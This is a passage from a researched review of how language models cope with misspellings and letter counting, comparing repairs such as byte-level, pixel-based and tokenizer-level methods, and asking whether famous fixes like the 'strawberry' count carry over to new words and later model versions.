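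Two of the three tests involve spelling a string and counting its characters. Smaller pieces make both easier for almost any string, so some of these fixes probably have little to do with rare tokens. The improvement on practical tasks described earlier is better evidence that the method is useful.

The table works only for the model it was made for. A company that changes the tokenizer or retrains the model, even slightly, has to build a new table, which takes between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight data-centre chips.

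Neither method restores a missing or wrong letter. They help when a typo produces a token the model handles badly, but most of the accuracy lost to typos has other causes.

### Training on typos and on varied cuts

Models already train on text with typos, because web text contains them. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) found that real misspellings harmed models of BERT's generation less than artificial ones did, even when every word was misspelled. It suggests the same explanation as Zhao and colleagues, that the real misspellings had appeared in the models' training data.

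Developers can also add typos to the training text on purpose. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), training with altered characters lowered a model's sensitivity to such changes from 0.30 to 0.17. Training with changes to whole words lowered sensitivity to character changes just as much. This suggests that the model did not mainly learn to read misspellings, because training on misspellings should then have helped more.

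The model may instead have learned to respond less to any small change. That would help with typos, but the model could also overlook differences that matter, as the image classifier did when it ignored changes from one digit to another. A sensitivity score can't detect this problem, because a model that ignored every change would get the best possible score.

Another approach keeps the spelling correct but varies how words are split into tokens. BPE-dropout, a method from 2020, skips some merges at random during training. In the toy tokenizer from the first section, "train" is usually one token. Skipping the merge of "t" and "rain" would leave those two tokens, while skipping the merge of "a" and "i" would leave five separate letters. StochasTok, from 2025, first tokenizes the text normally and then splits randomly chosen tokens into smaller ones. With both methods, the model learns from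 the same word split in different ways.

Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which BPE-dropout made models more tolerant of unusual splits of words into tokens. This should help with the part of the damage that comes from fragmentation, because the model will have trained on more single-letter tokens like the five in "trian". But BPE-dropout never changes the order of a word's letters, so the model still needs examples of misspellings to learn that "trian" means "train".

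Zhu and colleagues argue that training with varied cuts is an effective repair, because once a typo has broken up a word, the text no longer contains the information needed to restore it. But they didn't test any training method, so their results show only that the alternatives they tried are weak.

#### Putting the spelling back into the embeddings

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps the usual tokenizer but calculates each token's embedding from its bytes, so tokens with similar spellings start out with similar embeddings. A model with 124 million parameters became more consistent between clean and misspelled prompts on every summary measure. The typos added the same number of tokens as before, so the improvement came from the embeddings. The test had only 110 pairs of prompts, and the model often failed to give the right answer even when the spelling was correct.

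### Models that read bytes

The most thorough repair is to replace the usual tokens with bytes. A byte-level model receives "train" as five units and "trian" as the same five in a different order, so the misspelling can't produce rare fragments.

*ByT5* (2021) found that a byte model lost less accuracy than a similar token model under every kind of noise tested. On altered versions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing what happens next, the *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) scored an average of 8 points higher than a token model trained on the same data.

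Several later studies use the same five alterations. Two, deleting and repeating letters, resemble typing errors. The other three put the text in capitals, mix capitals and small letters at random, or put spaces between capital letters. These three leave the spelling intact but change nearly all the tokens, so they are especially hard for models that use tokens.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) gives separate results for each alteration. It compares a token model with byte models that had the same training data, all of it clean, and the same computing budget. These are the scores of the token model and of one byte model, SpaceByte++, on a test where guessing would get 25%:

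| Alteration | Token model | Byte model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted letters | 29.9 | 30.9 | +1.0 |
| Repeated letters | 27.8 | 29.3 | +1.5 |
| Spaced-out capitals | 31.1 | 31.0 | −0.1 |
| Random capitals | 27.1 | 35.8 | +8.7 |
| All capitals | 38.9 | 54.0 | +15.1 |
| Average | 30.9 | 36.2 | +5.3 |

Nearly all of the byte model's advantage came from the two rows about capital letters. It was barely ahead when letters were deleted or repeated, but the noise in those rows was so heavy that both models scored close to chance, which may have hidden a real difference. Another byte model in the same study, H-Net, had a higher average than SpaceByte++.

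More recent comparisons need the same caution. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that two byte models were clearly more robust than Llama 3.2 on these five alterations, and that its own model did especially well with capitals. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), each of the six models compared lost between 15 and 21 points on average.

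*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) is better evidence about typos, because it deleted, scrambled or replaced 10% of the characters in each word. Its model, which combines bytes and words, lost less accuracy than a token model in these tests as well, though it too had a particularly large advantage with capitals. But the byte model trained by Altıntaş and colleagues was no better than average with English noise. Reading bytes probably helps with typos, but less than the averages suggest.

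#### Speed and general ability

A text has at least four times as many bytes as tokens, so a byte model has much more to process. Most recent designs therefore process the bytes with a small network, group them into units of roughly a word, and do most of the computation on those units. The model itself can determine where to divide the text, rather than relying on a normal tokenizer.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, measured how much this grouping hurts performance. They trained small models from scratch and tested them on editing characters, such as inserting a letter into a word. At the larger of two sizes, a pure byte model, which processed every byte in every layer, scored 76.6%, the best model with grouping 71.5%, and a token model 39.7%. The design closest to the leading byte models, with most layers working on whole words, scored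 54.9%. But the token model trained 3.2 times as fast as the pure byte model and ran 3.6 times as fast.

These results are about editing characters. A model that is bad at inserting letters could still understand a question that misspells "explains" as "expkains".

Training a large byte model from scratch is also expensive, so Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted an existing token model instead. They started with Olmo 3 7B and first taught the new parts to imitate its tokenizer. They then trained the whole model on bytes. This took less than 1% of the text that developers typically use for pretraining. The average scores were:

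| | Olmo 3 (tokens) | Bolmo (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Character tasks | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |

Bolmo's training included examples of character tasks, which helped it on that row, but it still did better than a version of Olmo 3 trained on the same examples. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses elsewhere to the extra training rather than to the switch to bytes. If they are right, a company could convert a chat model to bytes without losing much general ability. At the end of 2025, however, all the leading models still used tokens.

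#### Reading text as an image

A model can also read text as an image. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares BERT with PIXEL, which divides an image of the text into small patches. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy in judging whether a review was positive, and PIXEL lost 3.5%. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT lost 23.7% and PIXEL lost 7.2%. A typo changes only a small part of the image and hardly affects the number of patches, whereas BERT's input grew by nearly a third.

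This is the largest advantage in any of these comparisons, and the errors were typos rather than capital letters. But BERT is an old model and neither model is a chatbot, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain with a model as capable as those behind ChatGPT.

### Which repairs could help with near misses

None of the experiments described above tested a near miss, but most of the repairs could not fix one because of how they work. A spelling checker has nothing to correct in *The Old Man and the Lake*, since every word is spelled correctly. LiteToken and GlitchPatch would leave the title's common tokens alone. A byte model would process the letters of "Lake" more directly, but a token model can already distinguish "Lake" from "Sea".

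Having a model rewrite the question first could make the answer worse. If it changed "Lake" to "Sea" in a book title, the model that answers couldn't detect the difference. An instruction to infer the intended meaning tends to have the same effect. It helps a user who misremembered the title, but not one who meant a different book or wanted to know whether the book they named exists.

Some evidence supports the opposite instruction. As the previous section described, GPT-3 found far more false details in questions when researchers told it to check for invalid assumptions. A chat service would need a prompt that tells the model to look past spelling mistakes but point out names and facts that don't match. Step-by-step reasoning may also help a model notice a changed detail, which would fit o3's lead over GPT-4o on altered puzzles.

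Training could go further, but examples with typos won't be enough, because they only teach the model that a small edit leaves the answer the same. The model also needs examples in which a small edit changes the answer, such as the chameleon puzzle with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, or the riddle about a cowboy who leaves on Monday. Developers would then have to test it on puzzles and riddles that weren't in the training set, since a model can memorise an altered riddle as easily as the original.

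## Whether fixed failures stay fixed

A model that has memorised the answer to an altered riddle looks repaired until someone alters the riddle again. A durable repair has to pass three checks:

- It carries over to new questions of the same kind. A model that can count the r's in "strawberry" should also be able to count those in "cranberry".
- It survives later versions of the model.
- It doesn't create the opposite error. A model that has learned to say "three" for "strawberry" shouldn't say "three" when someone deliberately writes "strawbery" and asks about that spelling.

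### Why a famous trick question stops being a good test

When a trick question becomes famous, people post the right answer online, and those posts may end up in the next model's training text. The model's developer may also train it on the question deliberately. Either way, the model can answer the question without having the skill it once tested.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that can count letters is right 99% of the time, and that a model that can't guesses correctly 40% of the time on an unfamiliar word. A right answer is then about 2.5 times as likely from the model that can count, and right answers on all of five unfamiliar words are about 90 times as likely. But if both models have memorised the answer for "strawberry", both are equally likely to get it right, and asking again doesn't help tell them apart. A wrong answer is still informative, because it shows that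 the model fails even on a question whose answer is widely available online.

A model can also appear to count letters when it is only guessing. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models that scored close to the 33% expected from random answers. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually one, so they would seem to count correctly if every test word contained the letter once. A fair test therefore needs new words with different correct counts.

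### From "strawberry" to "cranberry"

*AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, an August 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected early examples. In one, a user spelled out the word and counted three r's. ChatGPT replied that this was a clever way of splitting the word, but that there were still two. A reader commented that the r's in "raspberry" and "loganberry" were counted correctly. A habit of saying "two" would give the right answer for "loganberry", but not for "raspberry", which has three.

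GPT-4o later learned to answer the famous question. According to Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, it still had trouble counting the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users found that ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. The blogger minimaxir then tested ten models on both "strawberry" and "blueberry". Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash was right all 100 times it was asked about "strawberry". Most models were also right all 274 times they were asked about "blueberry", but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong. One of its answers misspelled the word as "blueberrby" and counted the extra b.

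Routing doesn't fully explain the errors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT's system for sending questions to different models had been broken, but minimaxir got the same errors by sending the question directly to GPT-5 Chat through the API. Tokenization doesn't fully explain them either. One user typed "blueberry" in several formats, including one that gave single-letter tokens, and ChatGPT answered "three" each time.

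That autumn, people asked ChatGPT whether any team in the NFL, the American football league, has a name that doesn't end in "s". None does. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Has a Stroke When You Ask It This Specific Question* that ChatGPT named two, the Miami Dolphins and the Green Bay Packers, then said that both end in "s" and repeatedly promised the correct answer without giving it. Some users eventually got the right answer. Landymore guesses that ChatGPT gave the question to a weaker model. The wrong opening may also have contributed to the failure, as with the black-capped birds, because ChatGPT then kept trying to find two teams that don't exist.

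*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that small changes to a question could still cause errors in November 2025. The leading models answered the plain strawberry question correctly, but Gemini failed on a version with an extra r and a parenthesis. Both a memorised "three" and a count based on the corrected word would be wrong for that spelling. Rabe and colleagues say that such examples were easy to find, but their screenshots show only a few attempts and give no failure rate.

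A month later, Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two Rs in strawberry* (2025) reported that the original error was back. It attributes the error to the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry". But GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 use the same tokenizer, according to the list in the first section, and GPT-5 Chat had been right 100 times out of 100, so the tokenizer can't explain why only GPT-5.2 failed. One wrong answer could be an occasional slip, so someone would have to repeat the 100 runs on GPT-5.2 to know whether it had lost the fix.

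On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users then asked about "cranberry", which also has three, and one got the answer "one". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s…’ test* (2026) reports getting "two" from GPT-5.5. The account had also announced that ChatGPT could now answer whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, but GPT-5.5 still told TechRadar's journalist to walk, which would leave the car at home.

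In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that Google's AI Overviews were finding p's in the word "Google".

### Fresh words in 2026

In these reports, the repair often failed to carry over, but people found the failures by looking for them. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) chose the words for *SyntaxBench* without regard to whether models failed on them. They drew words from a list of 236,736 English words, added random strings of the same lengths, and asked eight open models how many characters each word or string contained.

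Without reasoning, the models were right on 97.7% of single-token English words, but on only 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so some of this drop probably comes from having more letters to count.

The random strings help separate the two effects because they are the same lengths as the English words but have only 1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for English. Across all the tasks in the benchmark, the models did better on random text in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference between it and English. Letters seem to be harder to count in long tokens, and unfamiliar strings are evidently not the problem. An earlier benchmark, *CharBench* (2025), found that accuracy at counting a letter depended more on how often the letter occurs than on how the tokenizer splits the word.

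Larger models did better. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in the Qwen3.5 family rose from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. So these models have a general but imperfect ability to count characters in words they are unlikely to have met in a trick question.

### Known patches and guesses

Only one deliberate patch in this history is documented. Willison (2025) quotes from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude, the instructions that the company adds before a user's first message. Anthropic told Claude to number each word or letter before answering when asked to count. The company also told it to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, to check that the puzzle wasn't a new variant.

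Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, explains that these fixes were for Claude 3.7 and that Claude 4 no longer needed them. Breunig thinks Anthropic "almost certainly" dealt with the problems in training instead, which is plausible but an inference. If Anthropic did train Claude to check for altered puzzles, the training didn't carry over well, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved only about a third of the riddles without a trick.

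For ChatGPT, there are only guesses about how the strawberry error was fixed. minimaxir thinks the companies probably added the question to their training data, and TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded certain answers. Rabe and colleagues present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence of explicit training. But a model that had learned the answer from ordinary web pages would also get "strawberry" right and "cranberry" wrong, so its answers aren't enough to tell whether the fix was deliberate.

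### Is counting letters like reading a typo?

Both tasks are hard partly because tokens don't directly show how words are spelled. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that a token's embedding doesn't fully record its letters, especially those after the first, and that later layers have to reconstruct them. Models also use several layers to rebuild a broken-up word, as described earlier.

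However, counting letters requires a model to get from a token to its spelling, while reading "expkains" requires it to get from unfamiliar pieces to a word. Small pieces help with the first task and usually hurt the second, as the earlier tests with single letters showed.

The right response to a misspelling also depends on the task. A model that reads "strawberrry" as "strawberry" helps someone who wants a jam recipe, but it will miscount the r's. A model could understand typos very well and still count letters badly, and improving one ability may not improve the other. The strawberry story is good evidence about whether repairs carry over, but poor evidence about how well ChatGPT handles typos.

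### The questions GPT-4 failed and GPT-5 answered

The user who asked ChatGPT about mammoths, Camus and Chekhov found that GPT-5 correctly answered all but one of the questions that GPT-4 had failed. The exception was "Was I alive last year?"

The mammoth question was already circulating, but the tester made up most of the others, so OpenAI can hardly have patched them one by one. These results are therefore better evidence of a general improvement than a right answer about "strawberry".

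But the tester had kept these questions because the older model failed them, so any other model is likely to look better on them. Suppose two equally good models each fail 20% of odd questions at random. If someone collects 20 questions that the first model failed, the second will answer about 16 of them correctly and seem to have fixed most of the failures. The first model would do just as well on 20 questions that the second had failed.

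GPT-5 did better than that. With the same invented figures, a model no better would miss at most one of 20 questions only about 7% of the time. Related models also tend to fail on the same questions, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 simply had different weaknesses. So the result is moderate evidence that GPT-5 makes fewer mistakes of this kind, but it doesn't show how many fewer.

The tester also found that GPT-5 reliably gave the wrong answer when asked whether brachiosauruses had gone extinct by the Triassic period. It said yes, but they didn't exist until the late Jurassic, after the Triassic. A fair comparison would need to use new questions that nobody had tried on either model and count the failures of both.

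### *Humanity's First Exam*

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), is a much larger test, with 544 questions that are easy for people. Each of its 136 groups has an original question and three close variants, which rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture. The right answer may change too, so memorising one answer isn't enough.

The team asked each model every question six times. The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. The stricter score is the probability that a model gets a whole group right when it answers each of the four questions four times. For a question with c right answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is:

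C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Each question's score is C(c, 4)/C(n, 4), where c is the number of right answers in n attempts and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The group's score is the product of its four questions' scores. If a model answers three questions correctly on all six attempts and the fourth on five of six, the group scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%, although 23 of the 24 answers were right.

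The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers but averaged 86% on the strict score. Bad luck on some runs doesn't fully explain the drop. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it nearly always failed on the same few questions. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any wrong answer had wrong answers to only one of the four questions, so even these models can get one version of a question right and the next one wrong.

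#### Text questions

Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, caused 73% of the wrong answers. Typed questions don't have this problem, and the nine best models did better without images. Their strict scores were 83% to 97% on the 57 text-only groups, compared with 64% to 89% on the groups with images.

The reasoning and language part, which includes questions about events that never happened, is the closest to almost-right questions. Three models shared its highest strict score, 88.9%, which is equivalent to failing two of only 18 groups.

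In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. That is less than 1% of all answers. Most of the questions did not involve altered puzzles, so that figure is not the failure rate for them.

People made similar mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty. People were right 90.8% of the time on the originals that stayed in the benchmark, and the best models did better than that on a single try. The team didn't test whether people are consistent.

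#### Progress between versions

The benchmark also allows a comparison of OpenAI's models over time. These are the scores with reasoning at the highest setting tested:

| Model | Single answers | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |

Selection is a problem here too. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models, including GPT-5.5, failed it. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't used to select questions but scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.5, so selection is unlikely to explain most of the jump to GPT-6.1, unless GPT-5.6 Sol shares nearly all of GPT-5.5's weaknesses.

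Memorisation is also unlikely, because the team finished writing the questions in July 2026, before the newer models in the table were released, and has kept about 80% of them private. This is the strongest evidence that newer models have become better at easy questions in general. But none of the variants tests typing errors, so it can't show whether a model that answers correctly when a detail is changed also answers correctly despite a typing error.

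### Which repairs are likely to last

Fixes that patch a single example are the least likely to last. They correct the famous question, but models can still easily fail on similar ones, such as those about "blueberry" and "cranberry". A memorised answer can also cause the opposite error, where the model gives the familiar answer to a question whose wording someone has deliberately changed. An instruction in a system prompt can cover a whole class of questions, but it works only while the company keeps it there.

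ChatGPT could solve letter counting completely by running a short program. "Cranberry" would then be no harder than "strawberry", provided the model copied the word exactly, without correcting its spelling. But no program can determine whether someone who asked about *The Old Man and the Lake* meant another book.

Extra reasoning helps with a wider range of questions, but the benefit depends on how much reasoning the service allows. The table gives strict scores from *Humanity's First Exam* for mathematics and for following rules, which are mostly text tasks:

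| Model | Low reasoning | Highest reasoning | Average reasoning tokens at the low setting, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 92.5% | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.7% | 93.3% | 79 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 15 |

The newer version of each model did better at the highest setting but much worse at the low setting, probably because it reasoned far less there before answering. So an update can bring back failures on easy questions even though the model's best performance has improved. Someone who used ChatGPT at a low setting would notice only the failures.

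More reasoning isn't always better either. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of practical tasks that require attention to individual characters, found that accuracy rose and then fell as models reasoned for longer. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

A fix that changes how a model represents text should carry over to new words, because it gives the model information about every token's spelling. Rabe and colleagues add the first 16 bytes of each token to its embedding. In a small model, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4% and at naming a letter by its position from 10.3% to 16.2%. The model still had to learn how to use the added information, and its accuracy at reversing a word stayed at zero.

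Such a change would last only if developers kept it in each new model, which they are more likely to do if it also helps with ordinary text. The method slightly improved the prediction of ordinary text. But about three quarters of that gain remained when the researchers gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random, so most of the gain didn't come from correct spelling. Like the byte-level repairs described earlier, the method doesn't fix near misses.

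General improvement in the models has the best record so far of keeping failures fixed. It has carried over to private questions, and at full reasoning it has continued through several versions of OpenAI's models. But it may not fix every kind of failure, since GPT-5.4 lost about as much accuracy to keyboard noise as GPT-4o did. That comparison stops before GPT-6. Researchers could extend it by giving the newer models the same misspelled questions, and questions whose odd wording is intentional, at both low and high reasoning settings.
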